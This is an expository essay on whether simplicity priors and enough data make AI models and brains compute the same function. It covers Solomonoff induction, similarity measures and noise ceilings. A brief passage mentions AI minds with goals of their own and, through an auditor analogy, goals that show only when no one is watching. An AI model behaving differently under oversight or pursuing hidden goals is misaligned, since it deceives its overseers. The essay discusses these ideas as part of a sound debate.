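# Whether a simplicity prior and enough data make AI models compute the same function as the human brain

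## The argument and where it comes from

Artificial neural networks take their name and, loosely, their design from the brain, but how similar the two become after training is an open question. According to one argument, a well-trained AI model and a human brain should compute the same function, meaning the same mapping from inputs to outputs, even if nobody plans it and the steps in between differ. The reasoning is that any learning system that prefers simple explanations and takes in enough data will arrive at the same function. The human brain is such a system, and its data come from the same world as the model's.

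Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Successful learners favour simple functions over complicated ones that fit the data equally well.
2. With enough data, only one simple function still fits.
3. The brain is such a learner, and its data come from the same world as the data of AI models.
4. Therefore AI models and brains compute the same function.

The conclusion follows only from a strict reading of the premises. "Simple" must mean the same thing for a brain as for a computer, because a rule that is short in one language can be long in another. The brain's data and the model's data must determine the same function, which isn't guaranteed just because both come from the same world. "Enough" must refer to the amounts of data that real brains and models get, because an argument that assumes unlimited data would not apply to either.

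### Networks, training, priors and posteriors

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to other units. A new network has random weights, so its outputs are useless. During training, a program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many millions of times. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the target is the next word or piece of a word. The final weights determine which function the network computes.

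Many different functions can fit the same examples, so something besides the examples has to choose among them. In the theory of learning that something is the prior: the probability that each hypothesis has before any data arrive. The posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two:

posterior of a hypothesis ∝ its prior × the probability it gave to the data

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to"; a final rescaling makes the posteriors add up to 1.

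Suppose a lamp lights up red or green once a day, and a learner considers three possible rules for its color. The prior gives more probability to rules that take fewer words to state. The lamp alternates between red and green for six days, starting with red, and shows red on the seventh.

| Rule | Prior | After six days | After seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour is random, like a coin toss | 64% | 3% | 2% |
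| Red and green alternate, red first | 32% | 86% | 98% |
| They alternate for six days, then the lamp stays green | 4% | 11% | 0% |

The random rule starts with the highest probability, but that probability falls sharply because the rule gave the six-day sequence only a 1 in 64 chance. The two alternating rules both predicted every colour up to the sixth day, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at eight to one until the seventh day's colour rules one of them out. But a rule on which the lamp alternates for seven days and then stays green still fits the data, and there will be a similar rule on every later day. Data alone never eliminate all such rules, and only the prior keeps their probability low, so the argument needs premise 1 before it can reach premise 2.

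A neural network's prior is implicit in its architecture and in the way training changes the weights. The dialogue *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* explains how a preference for simplicity could arise there without being built in. (Solomonoff induction is an ideal, uncomputable method of prediction that gives shorter programs more weight and updates on the data.) Among programs of L bits, a rule that needs only k bits leaves the other L − k free. Every setting of the free bits gives another program for the same rule, so 2^(L−k) programs compute it. A program picked at random therefore computes that rule with probability 2^(−k), and each additional bit of complexity halves that probability. The dialogue treats a network's weights as analogous to the program bits, but experiments are needed to determine whether real training behaves this way.

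There is also an argument that any good learner should prefer simplicity. The "No Free Lunch" theorems show that, averaged over every possible problem, no learning method beats any other, and people often conclude that a successful learner needs special knowledge of its subject. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, answered that the problems people care about have structure, meaning they can be described briefly, and that a single bias towards simplicity works for all of them. If so, evolution and engineering could have arrived at this bias for the same reason. The result is a reason to want a simplicity prior, but it concerns an idealised learner and doesn't show whether brains or neural networks have one.

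The debate over how much data is enough began with how children learn grammar. Many linguists and psychologists held that the speech a child hears contains too little information for any learner, however good, to work out the grammar, so part of the grammar must be inborn. Chater and Vitányi (2007) addressed that claim by asking what an ideal learner could learn from the input alone. Premise 2 extends the optimistic view, that the input is enough, from grammar to everything.

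### From a universal learner to good compression

The idea that the brain is one general learner goes back at least to the 1970s, when Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, is more or less a single repeated circuit. Jeff Hawkins later popularised the proposal in *On Intelligence*. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes (2022) traces the idea from there to Jacob Cannell, a blogger on neuroscience and AI who coined the term "universal learning machine".

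In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell (2015) opposed "evolved modularity", the theory that the mind is a collection of inborn mechanisms, each shaped by evolution for its own task. He defined a universal learning machine as one that starts with a prior over possible models or programs, an initial utility function that defines what counts as good, and learning machinery. At each moment it takes in an observation and uses some computation to update an approximate posterior over its programs. Cannell expected the prior to contain far fewer bits than what the machine eventually learns, and he cited experiments in which a region of cortex that normally handles one sense took over the work of another. He estimated that 99.999 per cent of the adult mind comes from culture.

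Cannell then extended the argument to AI. If the mind is learned software, he wrote, then artificial general intelligence (a system with the full range of human mental abilities) could by default end up in a similar region of the space of minds, because it would run similar learning algorithms over the same general data. This is a milder form of premises 3 and 4, since he wrote only "could" and "similar". His post applies simplicity mostly to the learner's starting point, whereas premise 1 applies it to the function that the learner finds. His definition of a universal learner also includes a utility function, which the observations do not determine, so two such learners could agree on every fact about the world and still have different goals.

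In 2023, Cannell gave a second reason for the argument in the comments under Rob Bensinger's essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He wrote that artificial and biological networks converge in their internal representations partly because physics permits only a narrow set of "Pareto efficient" solutions, meaning designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. Cannell had already argued that the brain is such a design. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the announcement of a contest about that work, reports his claim that the brain is at a physical limit for speed, energy use and memory bandwidth taken together.

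Even if the brain lies on the Pareto frontier of physical efficiency, the inference that AI models will converge with it is shaky. A Pareto frontier is a range of trade-offs, and two designs on it can differ greatly. Cannell gave an example in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). He wrote that roughly the same amount of computation can train a brain-sized model on a single human lifetime of data, or a model a hundred times smaller for far longer, and that the two do not end up in exactly the same place. Physical efficiency narrows the range of possible designs, but showing that the remaining designs compute the same function requires a separate argument.

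Another participant in the thread under Bensinger's essay objected that Cannell's reasoning proves too much, because it implies that a perfect Solomonoff inductor on an impossibly powerful computer would think like a person. The inductor would learn from the same physical world, with the same aim of predicting the next observation, and it would do exactly the Bayesian updating that brains and networks only approximate. Cannell replied that such a machine would in effect recreate actual human brains inside its simulations. The participant agreed, but pointed out that people don't do this when they think about one another. The objection seems right about inner workings, but it is compatible with the more modest claim that the inductor and a very well-informed person would make the same predictions.

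The compression version is the most recent and the closest to the four premises. It comes from Samuel Hammond (2026), in *Time to take AI consciousness seriously*, an essay that uses the likeness of brains and networks to argue that some AI systems may have experiences. Hammond starts from the statement that learning is the same thing as compression, and the lamp shows what this means. A predictor that gives probability p to what then happens can record the event in −log₂ p bits. Under the coin-toss rule, a thousand days of colours take a thousand bits. Under the alternating rule they take the few bits needed to state the rule, and nothing more. In general the cost of a hypothesis is

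total length = bits to state the rule + bits to record what the rule fails to predict

If a rule's prior probability halves with every bit needed to state it, the rule with the highest posterior probability is also the one that minimizes the total bits needed to state the rule and encode the data with it. Favoring simple rules in this way is then equivalent to favoring compression.

Hammond compares the task to packing a suitcase, which can be done badly in endless ways but well in only a few. Networks whose learning algorithms share a bias for simplicity should therefore arrive at similar representations. He extends this to networks with different training data using the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that the representations of capable networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. He adds that the brain is "exquisitely efficient" and that its learning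 algorithms also optimise something. He concludes that it is reasonable to expect artificial networks to converge on brain-like solutions if their training environment is similar enough to the brain's.

The suitcase analogy makes the conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it. "A few" good ways to pack means more than one, and they may not look alike. Which ways are good also depends on what can be left out. A brain has to keep whatever helps a body survive on a small supply of energy, and it can discard most of what reaches the eye. Training, however, penalizes a language model for any word it fails to predict. Hammond allows for this difference with his condition about the training environment, and his argument depends heavily on that condition.

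### A shared world and a shared library

Both writers run together two routes to the conclusion that are better kept apart.

One route to the same function is through the world that models and brains share. Objects persist, light travels in straight lines, and any system that predicts its surroundings well has to capture such regularities somehow. This route doesn't require human beings in the data, so it would also apply to a network that learned only from an unattended camera, and to the brain of a creature on another planet.

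The other line of argument relies on human writing. Cannell describes training on internet text as distillation, which means training one network on the inputs and outputs of another system so that it imitates that system. Here, the system being imitated is the human mind, or a very large number of human minds. Hammond treats this as an added advantage of today's leading models. He suggests that, in the limit, a system that predicts human text well enough will stop memorising surface patterns and recover the process that generates the text, which he identifies with the brain's language networks.

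The routes lead to different predictions about whether a learner will share human errors. A learner shaped only by the world, with ample data, should not pick up a common human bias, but one that imitates human writers should, because the bias is in the text. Cannell counts human-like quirks in language models as evidence for his view, but they support distillation and count slightly against convergence through the world. Cannell also appealed to distillation in the exchange under Bensinger's essay, when someone asked whether intelligent aliens from another planet would be more alien than language models. He answered that they obviously would, because the models are distillations of human thought. But aliens live under the same physics, so if the shared world explained most of the similarity, they ought to be nearly as familiar as the models.

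The question matters because people who expect disaster from advanced AI and people who do not often disagree about how strange AI minds will be. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, drew humanity as a tiny dot in a vast space of possible minds and warned against assuming that anything true of humans holds elsewhere in it. His 2025 book with Nate Soares keeps to that picture. According to the summary in Mind Matters' *Fearing the Terminator* (2025), which is hostile to the book, developers grow modern AI instead of crafting it, lose control over what it becomes, and end up with "alien minds" that have goals of their own. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied within months in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Quintin Pope had objected earlier, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), that AI systems should occupy only a small corner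 of the space, as humans do, since they use similar processes and learn mostly from human text. This is a fair point against any argument from the sheer size of the space, because how strange AI minds turn out to be depends on where in it training tends to land. If training produces minds close to ours, people can hope to understand AI systems somewhat as they understand each other. *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* argues that a system without the human sources of ability would be hard to understand and so hard to align with its makers' aims. Minds similar to ours could still be unsafe, as Cannell makes clear. Two agents with an identical model of the world and different rewards may, he wrote, "end up killing each other", and humans, who share far more than a world model, are not reliably aligned with one another either.

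## What it would mean for a model and a brain to compute the same function

Two systems can give the same answers to familiar questions and different answers to new ones. They can also agree on every question and work out their answers differently. "Computing the same function" therefore needs a precise meaning before anyone can test whether AI models and brains do it. Four kinds of sameness matter, listed here from weak to strong:

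1. Agreement on familiar inputs: the systems give the same outputs on inputs like those they learned from.
2. The same function: they give the same outputs on every possible input.
3. The same representations: they also encode inputs with the same internal activity, up to a stated transformation such as renumbering the units.
4. The same algorithm: they reach their outputs by the same steps.

Read literally, the claim that AI models and brains compute the same function means that they produce the same output for every input. Hammond also expects them to have similar representations. The hope that people could understand AI systems roughly as they understand each other probably also depends on models and brains using similar algorithms.

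Even the literal claim needs some interpretation, because a brain and a language model have different inputs and outputs. A brain takes in light, sound and touch and sends out muscle commands, whereas a language model takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next word. Researchers deal with this difference by choosing a task that a brain and a model can both do, such as naming the object in a photograph, or by comparing their internal activity.

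### Toy cases that separate the four

A lookup table could list the doubles of 0 to 99 and give 0 for anything else. A tester who tries only whole numbers below 100 couldn't tell it from a program that doubles any whole number. At 100, the program gives 200 and the table gives 0. This input is out of distribution for the table, meaning unlike the inputs it covers. A simplicity prior would favour the program, whose rule takes far fewer words to state than the table.

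Two systems can give the same output for every input and still represent the inputs differently. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses XOR, whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, as an example of a function with several such solutions. One network might have a hidden unit for "only the first input is 1" and another for "only the second input is 1", and add them. A different network might have a unit for "at least one input is 1" and another for "both inputs are 1", and subtract the second from the first. The adding network has the same hidden activity for 0,0 and 1,1, while the subtracting network has the same hidden activity for 0,1 and 1,0. Each network distinguishes the pair of inputs that the other doesn't, so neither network's activity can be fully converted into the other's.

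The XOR networks' representations are not similar even under a very permissive definition. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) counts two representations as similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input, whatever its format. Most researchers want a stricter definition, because this one would count a photograph as similar to a scrambled file from which software can restore it.

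Sorting shows how algorithms can differ when everything else matches. Insertion sort takes items one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and interleaves the results. For 1,000 items in random order, insertion sort needs about 250,000 comparisons and merge sort fewer than 10,000, but both return the same list. Suppose two programs find the median of a list by sorting it and reading off the middle item, but one uses insertion sort and the other uses merge sort. An observer who recorded the programs' contents only when sorting finished would find identical representations and outputs, and would miss the difference in algorithm.

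The ranking is not perfect at the top, because two systems can also follow the same algorithm in very different codes. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer calculate with data that stay encrypted throughout. Decrypting the data at any step gives what the ordinary calculation would have contained at that step, but to anyone without the key, the activity looks nothing like the original. Lampinen and colleagues treat this as an extreme case and note that it is too slow for many practical uses. That may be part of the reason brains and networks use plainer codes.

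### Goals are a separate question

A chess program rates the positions it could reach and picks the move with the best rating. If a programmer changes one line so that it picks the move with the worst rating, the new version will choose a different move in nearly every position, even though it contains the same information about chess and runs almost the same algorithm. The two versions compute the same function from positions to ratings but different functions from positions to moves, so whether they count as computing the same function depends on which output we compare. An argument about how learners come to predict the world supports the claim that a model and a brain agree on something like the ratings, but not that they choose the same actions.

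Different goals can also produce the same behaviour. An employee who values honesty and one who only fears getting caught keep equally good accounts while an auditor is checking. Agreement between a model and a brain on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that their goals are the same.

### How researchers measure similar representations

Researchers show the same inputs, such as photographs or sentences, to a model and to a person or animal. They put the model's activity in a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. They put the brain recordings in a table Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, electrode or voxel (a small cube of tissue that a brain scanner measures). No column of X obviously corresponds to a column of Y, so researchers can't compare the tables entry by entry. In the formulas below, every column has an average of zero, and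 ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M.

Linear regression predicts each column of Y as a weighted sum of the columns of X. With B for the table of weights, the share of variance that the best prediction explains is

R² = 1 − (smallest possible ‖Y − XB‖²) / ‖Y‖²

Most figures for brain predictivity come from this method. Researchers choose the weights using some of the inputs and test them on the rest, often reporting the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. Testing on new inputs is essential because, with 1,000 photographs and 1,000 independent units, some choice of weights will reproduce any recording perfectly, including its noise. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved more generally, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, that a measure unaffected by any reversible linear transformation cannot distinguish between representations with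 at least as many independent units as there are inputs.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no fitted weights. For each system separately, the researcher calculates the distance d between the activity patterns for every pair of inputs, and then compares the two lists of distances:

RSA = rank correlation between d(xᵢ, xⱼ) and d(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs of inputs i and j

Suppose a model's distances are 1 for dog and cat, 5 for cat and guitar, and 6 for dog and guitar, and the brain's are 2, 7 and 9. Both sets of distances put the pairs in the same order, so the score is a perfect 1. *Representational geometry* explains that comparing distances avoids having to work out which neuron corresponds to which unit in the model.

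Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares how the inputs relate to one another, but it uses products of activity instead of distances:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The top line measures how strongly every model unit varies together with every brain channel, and the bottom line rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Patterns of activity that vary a lot count for more, which Kornblith and colleagues wanted because they had found that the largest patterns of variation recur in networks trained from different random starting weights.

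Mutual nearest neighbours looks only at which inputs are closest together. For each input i, the researcher finds its k nearest neighbours in the model, S(xᵢ), and in the brain, S(yᵢ), and calculates how many they share:

score = average over all inputs of |S(xᵢ) ∩ S(yᵢ)| / k

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this measure to compare AI models, typically by counting how many of an input's 10 nearest neighbours, among about 1,000 inputs, two models share. Two unrelated representations would share about 1 per cent of neighbours by chance. Their first attempts with CKA had shown only a very weak trend towards agreement. They argued that CKA is too strict, since it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but their main evidence for convergence therefore concerns close neighbours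 and not the whole arrangement of inputs.

A small example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Two networks add a pair of numbers, a and b. One has hidden units that contain a and 2b, and its output layer halves 2b before adding. The other has hidden units that contain 2a and b, and its output layer halves 2a before adding. Both networks compute the same function. The scores below are for the four inputs in which a and b are each 1 or −1.

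| Measure | Score for the two adders | Differences that the measure ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.00 | Any reversible linear mixing or stretching of the model's units, and any extra activity in the model |
| RSA, with straight-line distances | 0.50 | Rotation, overall scale, and any change to the distances that keeps their order |
| CKA | 0.47 | Rotation and overall scale |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 0.00 | Rotation, overall scale, the order of the neighbours, and everything farther away than the k nearest |

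All four scores are correct. The adders' representations are the same up to stretching, but they differ completely in which inputs lie closest together. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) notes that different measures often give conflicting results in real comparisons too. Regression is the most forgiving of the four for a large model, which can score perfectly if it contains everything in the brain recording, even if it also contains a lot that isn't in it. Some researchers therefore also try to predict the model from the neurons. Comparisons between networks of different sizes also need a correction.

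The choice of inputs can matter even more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tested this with vowels because acoustic measurements show how vowels are arranged independently of the models under test. Across fifteen languages, AI models trained on speech or other audio matched that arrangement with a median RSA score of 0.90. Simple sound features that involve no learning scored 0.85, untrained networks 0.50, and a network trained only on images 0.33. Since even untrained networks scored 0.50, that score doesn't mean two representations are half the same. When Khaous and Wisniewski changed which vowels they compared, while keeping the number of vowels fixed, the gap between two representations moved by 0.146 on average, which is more than twice the effect they were trying to measure (0.0545). Such choices made their rankings of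 languages unreliable, but not their rankings of models.

### The noise ceiling

A neuron doesn't respond in exactly the same way each time an animal sees the same picture. No model of the picture can predict the random part of the response, so even a perfect model would score below 1. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the standard formula for a correlation with responses averaged over r repeats:

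ceiling = √( signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / r) )

Suppose that 64 per cent of the variance in a neuron's response to a single showing is signal and 36 per cent is noise. The ceiling is √0.64, or 0.80. A model whose predictions correlate with the responses at 0.56 explains 0.56², or 31 per cent, of all the variance. As a share of the variance that any model could explain, that is

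(0.56 / 0.80)² = 0.3136 / 0.64 = 49 per cent

Averaging over four repeats would cut the noise variance to a quarter and raise the ceiling to 0.94. Raw correlations from two experiments are therefore comparable only if the experiments have similar ceilings.

A correlation has to be squared to give a share of variance, which is easy to forget. *TRIBE* (2025), which presents a model that predicts brain scans of people watching films, reports a correlation of 0.54 after dividing by the ceiling and describes this as 54 per cent of the explainable variance. Squaring the correlation gives about 29 per cent. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) correctly divides the explained variance by the squared ceiling.

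*How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* describes a related mistake. Researchers often estimate the ceiling by correlating responses from one half of the repeats with responses from the other half. After a correction for the number of repeats, the result is the highest share of variance that a model could explain, but many researchers treat it as the highest possible correlation. For the neuron above, the responses to two showings would correlate at 0.64. Treating 0.64 as the highest possible correlation would put the model at 88 per cent of the ceiling, when the true figure is 70 per cent. The note's literature review suggests that this mistake is more common than the correct reading.

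Maier and colleagues found another problem when the "repeats" come from different people. Brains differ in how they express the same signals, and the usual methods count some of those differences as noise. The estimated ceiling is then too low, which makes models look closer to perfect than they are. Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range in such cases. If 0.80 were only a lower limit on the true ceiling, the model's corrected correlation could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.70.

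### Why a high score need not mean shared computation

Even a correctly calculated score can be high for a model that works differently from the brain. One reason is that regression is flexible. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether the best-fitting model is the right one. They used linear transformations to fit twenty vision networks to about 4.5 million human judgments of which of three pictures is the odd one out. Then they used each network in turn as a stand-in for the human, generated artificial judgments from it with as much randomness as human judgments have, and fitted all twenty networks to those.

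Of the twenty candidate networks, the one that had produced the judgments was the best predictor of them less than 80 per cent of the time, even with millions of judgments. Guessing would pick the right network 5 per cent of the time, so a good fit is informative. But the network that had produced the data was always among the candidates, which nobody can assume when the data come from a brain. Avitan and Golan traced the errors mainly to the fitted transformations, which had changed the arrangement of the networks' representations.

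A deeper reason is that a function only loosely constrains the representations used to compute it. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed this for linear networks with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂. The hidden activity for an input x is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden activity but not the output, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q. The two adders are an example. Braun and colleagues also rearranged the hidden activity of a nonlinear network that reads handwritten digits, so that its activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the labels it predicted for the training images. When they used regression to predict one linear network's hidden activity from another's, the score depended mostly on how much irrelevant information the networks carried,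 and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

The same mathematics also gives a reason to expect some convergence. Braun and colleagues showed that if a linear network has the smallest possible weights, or tolerates random errors in its weights as well as possible, the training data completely determine how similar its representations of any two inputs are. Neither good performance on new data nor tolerance of noisy inputs has this effect. A preference for simple functions could therefore lead two learners to the same function but not to similar representations, which would also require a similar preference about how to implement the function. Brains, whose connections are noisy, and AI models, whose training often favours small weights, may both have such a preference. But small weights and tolerance of weight errors generally lead to different representations, so the two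 preferences would have to be nearly the same.

Similarity scores can also mislead when nobody has rearranged anything. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to compute two features of its input, an easy one that is linear in the input and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. It computed both perfectly, even for new inputs, and its last step was the same kind of yes-or-no decision for each. In the layer before that decision, however, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in activity and the hard feature for only about 5 per cent. Regression and RSA give more weight to whatever varies most, so their scores mainly reflect the easy feature.

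In an RSA comparison, this network looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy feature, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks, even though the networks trained on easy tasks couldn't do the hard ones. Part of the explanation is that networks learn easy features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the activity. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Hard features can also have several incompatible codes, as XOR does, so networks that compute the same thing may have little similarity in their activity.

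Whether brains have the same bias is an open question. If they do, a high score may mean only that a model and a brain share the easy features. *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* (Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield, 2020) had already raised a similar worry about vision, suggesting that RSA agreement between networks and brains might come mainly from pictures that look alike, such as faces, and from the broad contrast between animate and inanimate things. A noise ceiling based on predicting one person's brain activity from another's doesn't solve the problem. It leaves out anything that two people compute but encode differently, so a model could reach the ceiling without computing those things.

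Experiments that change a system's internal activity and observe the effect on its behaviour give stronger evidence. But researchers usually use the same measures to choose which activity to change, so these experiments can overlook the same features. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend studying behaviour as completely as possible, across many varied conditions. The recorded activity of a model that lacks a hard feature may be almost indistinguishable from a brain's, but the model will make mistakes on any task that needs that feature.

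## What a simplicity prior and unlimited data determine

Premise 2 holds that enough data rule out all but one simple function. Its closest counterpart in mathematics is the theory of Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The theory assumes unlimited data and computing power, so if a simplicity prior can lead any two learners to the same function, it should do so under these conditions. The theory guarantees a great deal of agreement about predictions but much less about anything the data don't determine, and part of the guarantee no longer holds when the learner has to run on a real computer.

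### Programs as hypotheses

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on a chosen universal computer. A universal computer can imitate every other computer, as a laptop could with unlimited memory. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. The results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results will reproduce it. For a random source μ, such as a biased coin, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the probabilities of its outputs.

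To get Solomonoff's prior, imagine feeding the universal computer random bits in place of a program. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here each program ends at the last bit the computer needs to read before it has printed x. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, give the example of a string of one hundred 1s. One hundred coin tosses would produce that string with a probability of about 10^(−30). But if a 30-bit program prints it, a computer fed random bits will print it with a probability of at least 2^(−30), or about one in a billion.

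Up to a constant factor, M is also a weighted average of the probabilities that all computable sources assign to x, where source μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)). The ideal learner therefore predicts with a weighted average over every program that still fits the data, rather than ever choosing one.

### A limit on total error

Suppose that some computable source μ produces a sequence of bits, and that the learner knows nothing about μ. Before each bit, take the difference between the learner's probability for a 0 and the true probability, square it, and average over the sequences that μ might produce. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these errors have a finite total, however long the sequence:

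total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 347. Over a million bits, the average squared error is then at most about 0.00035, so the predicted probability is typically off by less than 0.02. Over a trillion bits, it is typically off by less than 0.00002. Even if the sequence never ends, the learner is off by 0.1 or more at no more than about 35,000 steps on average.

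The proof starts from the true source's weight in the average, which is 2^(−K(μ)). M(x) is therefore at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the true probability of x, so encoding the sequence with the learner's probabilities takes at most K(μ) more bits than encoding it with the true ones. A probability that is off by s adds, on average, at least (2 / ln 2) × s² bits. These extra bits can't total more than K(μ) on average, and rearranging gives the bound.

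For a source with no randomness, the same reasoning limits the number of prediction errors. Whenever the learner gives the bit that comes next a probability of one half or less, it incurs at least one extra bit of loss, so with K(μ) = 1,000 this can happen at most about 1,000 times. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise puts the number of errors on the order of K(μ). *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that an endless sequence of 1s is especially quick to learn because its complexity is small.

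In this proof, simplicity matters only through the starting weight it gives the true source, which sets the limit on the learner's errors. Any prior that gave the source a weight of 2^(−1,000) would have the same limit, even one that favored complicated rules. Similarly, Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, attributes the learner's reliability to its giving some weight to every computable possibility, and he doubts that Occam's razor, the maxim of preferring simple explanations, adds anything.

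If he is right, premises 1 and 2 support each other less than they seem to. A learner with unlimited data from a computable source will end up with the right predictions as long as it doesn't rule out the true source at the start. Its preference for simplicity affects how soon it gets there and what it predicts about matters the data don't bear on.

The bound also applies only to the sequence that actually occurs. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) extends it to pairs of inputs and labels, such as photographs and the names of the animals in them, without assuming that later inputs resemble earlier ones. The learner's total extra loss is still no more than the complexity of the program that produces the labels, but the errors need not be spread evenly. A learner might label outdoor photographs perfectly for years and then make all its remaining mistakes on the first indoor photographs it sees.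 Two such learners would agree on familiar inputs but not yet compute the same function.

### How data overrule a prior

Suppose that hypothesis A is k bits simpler than hypothesis B, so A starts with 2^k times B's probability. Suppose also that B predicts better, and that each example favours it by d bits on average. That is, log₂ of the probability that B gave to the example exceeds log₂ of the probability that A gave to it by an average of d. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities, so their logarithms add up:

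log₂(posterior of B / posterior of A) = n × d − k, on average, after n examples

B overtakes A when n × d exceeds k, which takes about k/d examples. In the lamp example, the random rule started with twice the probability of the alternating rule, so k was 1. Each day favoured the alternating rule by 1 bit, so after six days it was ahead by 6 − 1 = 5 bits, or 32 to 1.

The table shows how long it takes to overcome a preference of 100 bits.

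| How A and B differ | d, in bits per example | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| A treats a two-headed coin as fair, and B expects heads every time | 1 | 100 |
| A treats a coin as fair, and B correctly expects 56 per cent heads | About 0.01 | About 10,000 |
| They differ on one input in a million, where B does better by 10 bits | 0.00001 | 10 million |
| They give the same predictions for every input that occurs | 0 | No number is enough |

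A starting preference of 100 bits favors one hypothesis over another by about 10^30 to 1, yet 10,000 examples cancel it if they favor the other hypothesis by an average of 0.01 bits each. This is why the claim that data bring learners together is partly right. But the number of examples needed depends on how often the hypotheses make different predictions. A learner may keep a wrong rule for rare emergencies through a vast amount of ordinary experience, even if the right answer would be obvious in an emergency.

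When d is 0, the posterior odds stay at 2^k to 1 however much data the learner sees. A learner that only doubles numbers below 100 gets no evidence about whether the rule continues at 100 or the answers drop to 0. If two learners' priors disagree about this, more examples below 100 won't resolve the disagreement, and neither learner has made a mistake.

The price of complexity can also grow with the amount of data. A network's weights are continuous numbers, and more data justify specifying them more precisely, which takes more bits. For many models of this kind, a theorem by Watanabe gives the total cost of the data, measured in natural logarithms, as roughly

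n × average loss + λ × ln n

Here λ measures the model's effective complexity, and in ordinary statistical models it is half the number of parameters. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) proves that −ln M, the negative log probability of the data under Solomonoff's prior, exceeds this amount by at most a constant. If a richer model has a λ larger by 10 and an average loss smaller by 0.01, it overtakes the simpler model when 0.01 × n equals 10 × ln n, at about 9,100 examples. With enough data, the difference in loss outweighs the difference in complexity, because n grows much faster than ln n.

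### Two computers, two ideas of simplicity

So far there has been only one universal computer. With two, U and V, the same object may have a short program on one and a long program on the other. The invariance theorem limits the difference:

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c, for every x

The constant c is the length of a program that lets U run programs written for V. It depends on the two computers and not on x, and people often cite it as proof that Kolmogorov complexity is objective. But a constant that is negligible for a very long object can easily reverse a ranking of two short rules. Suppose that rules A and B fit the data equally well:

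| | Shortest program for A | Shortest program for B | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer U | 20 bits | 50 bits | A, by about a billion to 1 |
| Computer V | 60 bits | 15 bits | B, by about 35 trillion to 1 |

The invariance theorem permits this whenever each computer needs at least 40 bits to imitate the other. Both learners prefer simple rules and update correctly, yet each assigns almost no probability to the other's preferred rule. If new data favoured A by 0.01 bits per example, the learner with computer V would switch to A after about 4,500 examples, but it would never switch if the data didn't distinguish A from B.

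*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a string of ten zeros. On a "natural" computer, the rule "zeros forever" has a shorter program than "ten zeros, then ones". On a "gruesome" computer, whose basic operations suit the second rule better, that rule has the shorter program. The name "gruesome" refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to mean green if already observed and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, and Solomonoff's theory alone gives no reason to prefer the computer on which "green" is simpler.

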